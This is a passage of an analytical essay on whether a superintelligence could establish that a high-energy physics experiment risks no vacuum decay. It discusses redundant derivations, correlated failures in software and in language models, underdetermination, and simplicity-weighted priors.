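The superintelligence could prove that no state meeting certain conditions leads to decay. To show that the experiment is safe, it would also have to know that its machine produces only states that meet those conditions, which mathematics alone can't establish. The theorem might assume perfectly aligned beams in a perfect vacuum, while the real machine has stray gas in the pipe and a magnet that shifts when it warms up.

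One solution is to choose conditions that are easy to check and leave a wide margin. Two protons colliding at the LHC have a combined energy of about two millionths of a joule, hundreds of millions of times less than the 500 joules needed to push the Higgs field over its barrier. No plausible fault in the LHC's construction could make up the difference, so the superintelligence would not have to know exactly where every magnet was. It would still need a separate argument that the field won't tunnel through the barrier.

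A theorem about Strumia's electron beams would have much less margin. In his simulations, the Higgs field settled harmlessly at a source strength of 90 on his scale but formed a bubble at 100. A superintelligence running such a machine at 90 would have to be sure that its description of the beams was accurate to within about 10% and that the simulated threshold was correct. Testing the machine at low power would reveal faults such as badly aligned magnets, but not effects that appear only near full power.

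### What could a superintelligence settle by thinking?

Much of the dispute about black holes could be settled without an experiment, and *Destroying the universe* also predicts that theory will settle the question. The physicists involved mostly accept the same laws but lack a complete calculation for a realistic black hole and the actual Higgs potential. The same is true of the electron beams, where a superintelligence could include the heating and collisions that Strumia left out. A superintelligence might still have to use approximations because of limited computing power, but it could test them in many more ways than physicists have.

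A superintelligence might even settle the question about the top quark with existing data. Hiller and colleagues estimated that an uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3 GeV in the quark's mass would be enough to establish at five standard deviations that the Standard Model's vacuum is not stable, provided the central value didn't change. The average mass from reconstructed top quarks already has an uncertainty of 0.29 GeV, but physicists disagree about how to interpret that average. A superintelligence might resolve the disagreement with better calculations of how top quarks are produced and decay.

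If the number is the right mass for the stability calculation, the result is 5.1 standard deviations from stability. But if the right mass is 0.9 GeV lower, the result is only about two standard deviations away, and somebody would have to measure the mass again. Baer and Barger expect that a future electron-positron collider could measure it to within a few hundredths of a GeV. If the existing data contain too little information, a superintelligence can't replace that measurement by thinking more.

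A superintelligence also cannot tell by thinking alone whether a magnet is where the plans put it. It would need instruments to check, and it would have to consider how they might fail. But it could look for a misplaced magnet before running the experiment, which it could not do for an undiscovered law of nature.

Suppose that better calculations, wide margins and careful inspection reduced the chance of a model error from one in a thousand to one in a million. If the chance of disaster after such an error stayed at one in a thousand, model errors would add only one in a billion to the floor. The total in the ledger would fall from about two in a million to about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the theory is wrong.

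## Redundant derivations: when independent checks multiply and when they do not

A superintelligence could derive its conclusion in several different ways and allow the experiment only if every derivation found it safe. A dangerous experiment would then go ahead only if all the derivations were wrong. If three derivations each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is:

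10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

This is a million times lower than for a single derivation. But derivations of the same result usually have something in common, and even a small overlap means their error probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

### The effect of a common cause

Suppose that 1% of failures come from something all three derivations share, such as the same wrong value for the top quark's mass, which makes all of them wrong together. The chance of a shared failure is 1% of 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵. The other 99% of failures are independent, so each derivation also has a 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ chance of failing by itself. The chance that all three are wrong is about:

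10⁻⁵ + (9.9 × 10⁻⁴)³ ≈ 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This common-cause failure makes the result ten thousand times worse than independence would.

| Number of derivations | Chance that all are wrong, if independent | Chance that all are wrong, if 1% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

With shared failures, a second derivation reduces the risk about 90-fold, a third reduces it by only another 9%, and more add almost nothing. Reducing the overlap between failures helps much more. For three derivations to reduce the risk to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, no more than one failure in a million could be shared. That would be very hard to confirm. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between programs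 that have to be extremely reliable.

### Three arguments about black holes

Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's black-hole study as an example of how several arguments can support each other. The study has three layers of argument, and each later layer matters only if the ones before it fail.

Giddings and Mangano's first argument was that microscopic black holes evaporate. They acknowledged that Stephen Hawking's original derivation relied on apparently invalid assumptions about extremely high frequencies, but physicists have since derived the same effect in several ways that avoid this problem. Evaporation is also expected for a more general reason. In quantum mechanics, an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and ordinary particles could carry away every conserved property of a black hole made from them.

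If the holes did not evaporate, most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have been making them for billions of years, and matter slows a charged hole as it slows any charged particle. The Earth would stop charged holes with masses of up to about 7 TeV, half the LHC's maximum collision energy (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV). The Sun would stop much heavier ones. Since the Earth and the Sun have survived, charged holes appear harmless.

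A black hole that lost its charge without evaporating could pass through the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of the Earth and Sun would not show that such holes are safe. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop neutral holes. The survival of these stars rules out stable holes if extra dimensions change gravity out to distances of more than about 15 ångströms. Stable holes would endanger the Earth before the Sun dies only if that distance were more than about 200 ångströms. Either limit could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, and the stars would still rule out every case that endangers the Earth.

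The chance that all three arguments fail is the chance that the evaporation argument fails, times the chance that the charge argument fails given that the first has failed, times the chance that the star argument fails given that both have failed. The last two chances may be much higher than if each argument were considered alone. Someone who learned that black holes don't evaporate would have good reason to doubt other things physicists believe about them.

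The arguments about evaporation and charge depend on similar quantum principles, but this overlap makes them less likely to fail together. A hole loses its charge when its electric field creates pairs of particles, a process closely related to Hawking radiation. If physicists were wrong about both processes, the hole would not evaporate but would keep its charge, so the Earth or the Sun could stop it. Both arguments fail only if holes discharge without evaporating. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but could not rule it out. Discharge takes place outside the hole's horizon, while evaporation involves the horizon itself, so some unknown property of the horizon might prevent only evaporation.

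The arguments about charge and stars share a more troublesome premise: that cosmic rays have already made many of these holes. If energetic cosmic-ray collisions were rarer than physicists think, both arguments would be weaker. Giddings and Mangano allowed for this by assuming that the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, despite growing evidence that they are not. A heavy nucleus divides its energy among many protons and neutrons, leaving less for each collision. Assuming the worst is a good way to deal with a shared premise, but it requires someone to have identified the premise first.

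### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In software, it is easier to measure how often separate attempts fail together. In N-version programming, several people write programs for the same task without consulting each other, and a computer runs them all and takes a majority vote of their outputs. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

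Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more, and compared the results with those of a program that had already been tested several million times.

The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed. About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision.

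The published counts also show how much each extra program would help. When one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test about 1.8% of the time. When two had failed, a third failed about 8.5% of the time, and when three had failed, a fourth failed about as often. Three programs chosen at random would all fail together about once in a million tests. That is about 600 times less often than a single program fails, but thousands of times more often than if the failures were independent.

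Majority voting among three programs helped less, reducing the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%. This is a good reason for a superintelligence to require all its derivations to agree.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the findings. They argued that the task was too small, the testing was inadequate, and a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said an experiment at UCLA had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, just as unrelated bugs made two Lean checkers accept the same false proof.

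They also pointed out that UCLA's 64-page specification had told the programmers which algorithms to use, which left less room for diversity. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then studied 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson had the better evidence, though they claimed only that independence had failed for the problem they tested.

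### Why teams that never meet fail together

Separate teams can make the same mistakes because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how this works. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team fails on case x. On that particular case, two separate teams fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which case will come up, so the overall chance is the average of θ² across all cases:

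average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the value under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between cases, and is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose one case in 100 is hard. Each team has a 10% chance of failing on a hard case and never fails on the others, so it fails on one case in 1,000 overall. The chance that two teams both fail is 0.01 × 0.1², or 10⁻⁴, instead of the 10⁻⁶ that independence would give. For three teams it is 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁹.

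For three teams, this is the same result as when 1% of failures are shared, but here a fourth team would reduce the chance that all of them fail to 10⁻⁶. Knight and Leveson's programs behaved much like this, since adding a third or fourth program reduced the chance of total failure about twelvefold. If every team were certain to fail on some of the same cases (θ = 1), extra teams could not help with those cases.

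Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. If the methods are A and B, the chance that both fail is:

(average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, it is negative, and the two methods together do better than they would if their failures were independent.

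This may be difficult to achieve. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. It was negative in another experiment, but they describe that case as contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. They also warn against sacrificing too much reliability for diversity. Using one good method twice may be safer than combining it with a very different but much worse one.

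### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A superintelligence might ask other AI systems to check its work. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers, using 23 models, five coding systems and three programming languages. The AI programmers produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

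Redundancy still helped, but the average number of failures fell only about threefold, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three with majority voting. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, and a million tests were too few to measure their remaining risk.

Models also often give the same wrong answers to exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs.

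*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using another measure of similarity. If the trend continued, a superintelligence's most capable reviewers would be the most likely to repeat its mistakes. But the trend may partly reflect the questions, because better models get the easier ones right and their remaining errors are on those that mislead almost everyone.

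Voting cannot fix errors that most models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote often failed to select it. Letting any one objection stop an experiment would make better use of such a minority, but it would also cause many false alarms.

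No rule for combining models' answers helps if every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found 17, or 5.2%, that none of them solved. A statistical model based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail. Two reviewers might therefore disagree often enough to seem independent and still miss an error that every other reviewer also misses.

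### Copies of one mind

Copies of a superintelligence would be capable reviewers and easy to make, but they would all have the same knowledge and beliefs. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests this kind of redundancy on rough numerical estimates. When one small model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered almost independently around an average, but that average could be wrong. Running the model more times gives a more precise value for the average but doesn't bring it closer to the truth.

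Switching to a different model helped less than one might hope. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme questions, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a standard formula for how many independent votes n correlated votes are worth:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two votes. With a correlation of 0.65, fifteen votes are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.6.

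A thousand copies of a superintelligence would catch one another's random errors. But if the original had overlooked a way of triggering vacuum decay because of a false belief, the copies would probably overlook it too. To avoid this, the superintelligence would have to make its reviewers different on purpose.

One option is to use different mathematical methods, as physicists have done for vacuum decay around black holes. This protects against a mistake in one method, but not against a simplification that all the methods share.

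The superintelligence could also train new minds on different material. It might give some of them only raw measurements, without the accepted conclusions, so that they could not inherit a mistake like the usual explanation of Castle Bravo. These minds might be worse physicists. If every reviewer had to approve the experiment, adding a weak one could not make disaster more likely, but it might block safe experiments.

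Different evidence is probably more valuable than different training. The survival of white dwarfs is useful evidence about black holes because it doesn't depend on Hawking's theory. A hundred new derivations of Hawking radiation would not provide the same protection, because someone who doubted the quantum principles behind them would have reason to doubt every derivation.

Finally, some reviewers could try to show that the experiment is dangerous. Ord and colleagues recommend having a "blue" team try to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team argue for danger, with the two repeatedly criticizing each other. A red team might think of dangers that the safety argument leaves out, such as Strumia's electron beams. It could also look for premises that all the derivations share, much as hardware engineers search for faults that would disable every backup. But a red team made of exact copies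 would share the blue team's blind spots.

No study has measured how much these precautions would reduce the overlap between a superintelligence's derivations. If they reduced the share of failures common to all three derivations from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that all three were wrong would fall from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁶.

### The ledger after redundant derivations

Suppose redundancy is the only protection against model errors, without the wide margins and inspections that might also reduce them. If there are three derivations and 1% of failures are shared, the chance of a model error falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵.

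| Kind of error | Chance of the error | Chance of disaster if it occurs | Contribution to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Model | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Theory | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Any of them | about 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ |

The 1% figure is illustrative, but it is close to the 1.8% in Knight and Leveson's data. Even if 10% of model errors were shared, they would add only one in ten million to a floor of one in a million. The chance of a theory error stays at 10⁻³ because the derivations may all rely on premises that every known theory shares.

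## Theory errors: whether unknown physics leaves a floor for every reasoner

A superintelligence could check every calculation, inspect every magnet and derive its result in a dozen ways, and still be wrong because a law of nature changes under the conditions its experiment creates. The possibility of such a theory error now accounts for nearly all of the floor in the ledger.

There is an argument that no reasoner can remove the risk from unknown physics. Any finite set of observations fits many different laws, some of which differ only in what they predict for conditions that the experiment would create for the first time. A superintelligence would have the same observations as everyone else, so it could not rule these laws out either. But this does not show how much credence the dangerous laws deserve, which might be one in a thousand or too little to matter.

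### Laws that fit the same evidence

Suppose a physicist measures some quantity y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and gets 0, 1, 2 and 3. The obvious law is y = x, but this one fits equally well:

y = x + c × x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The extra term is zero at all four measured points, whatever the value of c. At x = 4, the simple law predicts 4, while the law with the extra term predicts 28 if c = 1. Measuring y at x = 4 would distinguish the two, but someone could then multiply the extra term by (x − 4), and the laws would agree at x = 4 and differ at x = 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* notes that infinitely many curves pass through any finite number of points, but also that scientists rarely choose theories just by fitting curves. The example therefore doesn't directly show anything about physics.

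In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar problem using an invented colour. An object is "grue" if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the next one we find will be blue.

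In a doomsday experiment, the equivalent of an unobserved emerald is an untested concentration of energy. Under one possible law, the vacuum is stable however much energy is concentrated in one place. Under another, it is stable up to the highest concentration that has ever occurred, but decays above it. The experiment would be the first observation to distinguish the two laws.

### Theories nobody has thought of

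Few people would worry about grue emeralds, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks the history of science gives a better reason for doubt. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it was better than every rival they knew, and someone later thought of a very different theory that the old evidence supported just as well. His examples include the successive theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes, Newton and modern physics. He concludes that our best theories probably also have equally well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of yet, known as unconceived alternatives.

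The orbits of the planets show how hard it can be to notice an error in a theory. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for an oddity in Mercury's orbit and named the missing planet Vulcan, but it did not exist. The right explanation was general relativity, which nobody had thought of yet.

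Another philosopher, Philip Kitcher, replied to this kind of doubt by asking for an actual rival theory, so that scientists could decide whether it was serious. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, because scientists can change their minds when a rival appears, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to run an experiment that might kill everyone.

Anjan Chakravartty calls Stanford's argument from history a "red herring". Magnus (2009) disagrees, arguing that unconceived alternatives explain why science falls short when it does. But all the evidence concerns human scientists. A superintelligence with the nineteenth-century measurements of Mercury might have found general relativity decades before Einstein. The historical record is therefore a good reason for physicists to doubt their theories, but a weaker reason for a superintelligence to doubt its own.

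Unconceived alternatives also make it hard to assign probabilities to theories. The statistician George Barnard raised the problem with Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics, in an exchange published in 1962. *G.A. Barnard* (2014), a blog post that reprints the exchange, records Barnard's point that probabilities add up to one only if they cover all the possibilities. We can't meet that condition in physics, because nobody can list all the possible theories.

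In 1970 Abner Shimony suggested that scientists assign probabilities to seriously proposed hypotheses and to a "catch-all" hypothesis that covers everything else, as *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* describes his approach. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines the catch-all as the hypothesis that all the available theories are false.

Suppose a physicist gives theory A a probability of 60%, theory B 30% and the catch-all 10%. An experiment then refutes B. If A and the catch-all predicted the result equally well, A rises to about 86% and the catch-all to about 14%, so eliminating a known rival has made the unknown theories more probable too. But nobody can calculate how well the catch-all predicts anything, or the chance of disaster if it is true, because it is a mixture of theories that nobody has described.

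A superintelligence could improve on this by thinking of more theories. In the version of Bayesian reasoning Wenmackers helped develop, a new theory gets its probability from the catch-all, and the older theories keep their relative probabilities. A new theory C might get 4 of the catch-all's original 10 percentage points, leaving 6. A superintelligence could repeat this many times and work out what each new theory implies for the experiment. The catch-all would shrink, but these rules don't determine how much of it should remain.

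### How much weight an exception keeps

Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction does not need a catch-all, because it covers every hypothesis that a computer program could express. It gives each program that would produce the observations a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits.

Learning anything from experience requires some preference of this kind. Suppose someone gives equal weight to every possible eleven-digit sequence of zeros and ones, and then sees ten zeros in a row. The two remaining sequences, one ending in zero and the other in one, still have equal weight, so the observer has learned nothing about the next digit. *Simplicity and indifference*, a philosophy blog post, makes this argument and suggests favouring simpler hypotheses instead.

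Now compare a simple law, T, with a law T′ that adds a dangerous exception and takes k more bits to write. Bayes' theorem gives their relative probability after the evidence E:

P(T′ given E) / P(T given E) = [P(E given T′) / P(E given T)] × [P(T′) / P(T)]

If both laws fit the evidence equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1. The second is about 2⁻ᵏ, so the left side is also about 2⁻ᵏ.

| Extra bits in the exception | Weight relative to the simple law |
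|---|---|
| 10 | about 10⁻³ |
| 20 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100 | about 10⁻³⁰ |

A trillion more observations that fit both laws would not change these numbers. Anyone who accepts the weights must also accept these numbers as a floor for every reasoner with the same evidence. But the floor can be very low. A hundred bits can encode only about twelve characters of text, so an exception for a particular machine and date would probably take more than that to specify, and its weight would be less than 10⁻³⁰.

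### A second vacuum may cost only a few bits

A dangerous law doesn't have to contain anything as contrived as a date. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, gives the general formula for the energy of a simple field of strength φ:

V = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + c₅φ⁵/Λ + c₆φ⁶/Λ² + …

Here m is the mass of the field's particle, and Λ is the cutoff, an energy above which the theory may no longer hold. The numbers c₃, c₄ and so on are usually around 1. Carroll uses the formula to explain why the later terms hardly matter at low energies, where φ is much smaller than Λ. The formula also shows how easily physicists could miss a second vacuum.

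Suppose the odd powers are absent, m is tiny compared with Λ, and c₄ = 0.1, c₆ = −1 and c₈ = 1, with no further terms. At φ = 0.01Λ, the φ⁶ term is only a thousandth as large as the φ⁴ term, so experiments there would probably miss it. But at φ = 0.7Λ, V is about −0.04Λ⁴, which is below its value of zero in the ordinary vacuum. The field therefore has a lower-energy state that is hard to detect with experiments at small φ. If c₆ were +1, there would be no such state, so its existence here depends on a sign that takes one bit to specify.

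The formula is unreliable when φ is close to Λ, because all the omitted terms may matter there. The example shows that a second vacuum is easy to describe, but not that one exists. The Standard Model may need no extra bits to have one, since most measurements of the top quark's mass imply that it already has a lower-energy vacuum. A law that makes this vacuum much easier to reach than physicists think might require extra bits.

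If such a law took ten more bits than the safe one, its relative weight would be about one in a thousand, the same as the ledger's illustrative figure for theory errors. Exceptions that need 100 bits or more would add little in total unless there were an enormous number of them. The floor therefore depends mainly on the simplest dangerous theories, which are also the ones a superintelligence is most likely to think of.

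### Where known physics protects us

Carroll mainly wanted to show that undiscovered physics cannot affect everyday life. He relied on effective field theory, which describes nature accurately below a cutoff energy without requiring detailed assumptions about what happens above it. His argument is the best reply to the idea that any law might have an exception anywhere.

Unknown physics could affect ordinary matter by changing how the known fields behave or by adding new ones. Changes to the known fields would appear in the later terms of formulas like the one for V, which are small when the energy is far below the cutoff. Carroll puts the cutoff at 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV) or more, because colliders have thoroughly tested collisions between individual particles up to that energy. He puts the upper limit of everyday physics, including the nuclear reactions in the Sun, at 10⁹ eV. Everyday energies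 are therefore at most 1/100 of the cutoff, so a term that depends on the square of that ratio shrinks by a factor of at least 10,000.

New fields would have shown up in colliders. If an unknown particle interacts with electrons, a principle called crossing symmetry implies that collisions between electrons and their antiparticles can also produce it. An earlier collider at CERN measured how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays, which reveals how many kinds of light, weakly interacting particle it can decay into. The result was 2.9840 ± 0.0082, which rules out any beyond the three known neutrinos. Undiscovered particles may still exist, but they must be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to affect everyday life.

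An effective field theory includes an estimate of its own limits, which older theories lacked. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail. It failed for strong gravity, but it could also have failed for very weak gravity or for antimatter. An exception within the limits of an effective field theory would violate a basic principle such as quantum mechanics, relativity or locality (that distant events don't directly affect each other). Carroll admits that this could happen and that his argument is not an "airtight proof", but such an exception would have to be much stranger than a changed sign.

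None of this protects an experiment far beyond the cutoff. Carroll himself writes that new physics is possible much above 10¹¹ eV, and the Higgs field's barrier is at about 10¹⁹ eV (10¹⁰ GeV), 100 million times higher. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) says that physicists do not know precisely what they would have to add to the Standard Model at higher energies. Most respondents in the vacuum-decay survey expected the Standard Model to fail or need changing there. *Spacetime emergence* (2024) says more generally that a theory's success justifies relying on it only in the "familiar" conditions where people have tested it.

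Whether an experiment goes beyond tested physics depends on the energy per particle, not the total. A speeding bullet carries far more energy than a collision at the LHC, but each of its protons has only about 0.01 eV. A superintelligence could therefore build very large machines without leaving tested physics, and for those the chance of a theory error might be far below one in a thousand. That estimate doesn't apply to Strumia's electron-beam machine, because each electron would have an energy far above the cutoff.

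### Would a final theory leave any rivals?

Perhaps a superintelligence could find a theory that holds at all energies, and then show that no other theory fits the evidence. Physicists have sometimes made a similar case for string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, but no experiment has confirmed the theory.

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013) examined when a failure to find alternatives to a theory is evidence for it. A long search is more likely to fail if few alternatives exist, and a theory with few alternatives is more likely to be right. A failed search can therefore support the theory indirectly.

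How much a search that finds nothing helps depends on how good the search is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious rival theory exists, and that a search would find it 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a rival exists falls to about 9%. If the search would miss a rival only once in a million times, the chance falls to about one in a million. A superintelligence's failure to find a rival could be much better evidence that none exists than a human's. But the superintelligence would have to know how often it misses theories, including those unlike anything it has thought of, so it would still face doubt about its own reasoning.

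Critics have questioned how strong this evidence is. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), Menon argued in 2019 that a failed search provides significant support only if one starts with implausibly fine-tuned probabilities. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful field. Another worry is that scientists may find no alternatives simply because the problem is hard. The original proof assumed that a problem's complexity is unrelated to the number of alternatives, but *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without that assumption.

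Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, objected that string theory, which its supporters often call "the only game in town", does have alternatives. He accepted that such arguments help scientists decide which theories to pursue, but thought them too weak to show that a theory is reliable. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) adds that cautious scientists usually claim only that their theory is the best available.

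Rovelli is right about string theory, since physicists who have spent their careers on a theory are poorly placed to judge how hard they have looked for others. A superintelligence could search more fairly, but it would still have to decide what counts as a rival theory. It might prove that only one theory is consistent with quantum mechanics, relativity and the existing data, but it would be assuming that quantum mechanics and relativity hold in the experiment. Any theory also has a rival that is identical except for an added exception. A failed search for rivals cannot rule out that theory, so how much weight it gets depends on how strongly one prefers simple theories.

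### How much does the argument prove?

The exact weights are less objective than they look, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that in a "gruesome" language, a sequence that starts with zeros and then switches to ones can be simpler than one of all zeros. Similarly, if a language had a single symbol for "the vacuum decays above this energy", the dangerous law might need hardly any extra bits.

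A theorem shows that translating a program into another language adds at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. But a 100-bit translator is long enough to turn a relative weight of 10⁻³⁰ into 1. Predictions from different languages also converge, but only in the limit of endless data, which doesn't help someone who has to decide now. In languages that nobody designed to make one particular disaster easy to describe, a changed sign should still take far fewer bits than an exception for one machine on one date. A superintelligence could rely on that comparison, but not on the exact exponent of the relative weight.

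No computer can calculate Solomonoff's weights exactly, so even a superintelligence would have to approximate them. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that any computable method of assigning probabilities gives zero to some computable sequence. A computer can generate such a sequence of binary digits by running the method and always choosing the digit to which it gives the lower probability. The method never gives the correct digit more than a 50% chance, so its probability for the whole sequence at least halves with each digit and tends to zero. A superintelligence might therefore report a risk below the Solomonoff floor just because its method had left out a possible law.

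Another objection is that equally strange laws could make it fatal not to run the experiment. "The vacuum decays if anyone runs this machine on Tuesday" is about as long as "the vacuum decays unless someone runs this machine on Tuesday", so the two laws would have similar weights and roughly cancel out, much like the risks of dropping and not dropping a pencil.

This objection works for contrived exceptions but not for simple ones. Describing a law with an energy threshold takes only an energy and an effect, while describing a law that harms people for staying below the threshold requires specifying who should have exceeded it and by when. If the first description took 20 extra bits and the second 60, the first law would be about a trillion times more probable. The objection therefore removes very little of the part of the floor that matters.

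Taken strictly, the argument also leads to general scepticism. Some possible law fits all the evidence so far and makes boiling an egg tomorrow fatal, but that is no reason to stop boiling eggs. The philosopher André Kukla proposed a method for constructing rivals to any theory, such as one in which the world obeys the theory only when someone is watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses such rivals as versions of Descartes's evil demon, a being that deceives us about everything. They threaten all knowledge equally, so they give us no special reason to doubt science.

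The mere existence of a rival law is therefore not a good reason to cancel an experiment. A better reason is that the experiment goes beyond the range where effective field theory applies, into conditions where physicists already expect their theories to change. A collider far above the cutoff would do this, but an experiment with an egg would not.

### Would an AI that prefers simple theories miss the danger?

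A question on the forum LessWrong, *What qualities does an AGI need to have to realize the risk*, applies this problem to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The questioner assumes that vacuum decay is possible and would destroy everything, with no way to outrun it, but that the AI knows none of this. The AI follows Occam's razor and prefers the simplest theory that fits the evidence. It finds one that explains everything in nature, including black holes and supernovae, and in which the vacuum is stable. A more complicated theory also fits, and correctly predicts that one of the AI's experiments would destroy the vacuum. The questioner could not see how to make the AI careful without hardcoding it to reject any theory that rules out vacuum decay.

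This would be a real danger for an AI that kept only the simplest theory, but less of one for an AI that weighted every theory by its simplicity. Occam's razor is a good reason to think the simplest theory more probable, but not to treat it as certain. If the dangerous theory took 20 more bits to describe, the second AI would give it about a millionth of the simplest theory's weight, and could include that in its estimate of the risk.

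Hardcoding would be a poor solution because the AI would have to reject a theory even if it was true, and would have no protection against disasters its programmers had not thought of. Weighing theories does not require anyone to name the danger in advance, but it works only if the AI considers the dangerous theory. An AI with limited computing power might examine a million simple theories and stop just before reaching it.

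One reply in the discussion was that an AI able to perform such an experiment would probably know about the danger. This is probably right for vacuum decay, because physicists have discussed it for decades. It is less convincing for dangers in general, because people can know how to build a machine before they know everything it might do. CERN was already planning the LHC when physicists realized that it might make black holes.

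### What only observation can settle

A superintelligence could greatly reduce theory errors just by thinking. It could find theories that physicists have missed and work out what each implies for the experiment. Some would conflict with existing data, as Newton's theory conflicted with the measurements of Mercury's orbit. Others would predict no harm from the experiment, or would restate another theory in different mathematics. This work would move probability out of the catch-all and into theories with known consequences.

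If two theories make the same predictions for every observation so far, however, better reasoning cannot make the evidence favour one of them. At most, it can show that one is simpler. Choosing between them on evidence requires a new observation for which their predictions differ.

That observation can come from outside the doomsday experiment. The same conditions may already have occurred somewhere in nature, and a dangerous law might also leave small traces at lower energies. In the example with a second vacuum, measurements at φ = 0.01Λ would reveal the φ⁶ term if they were accurate to better than one part in a thousand. A superintelligence could work out where to look for such traces and design instruments sensitive enough to find them.

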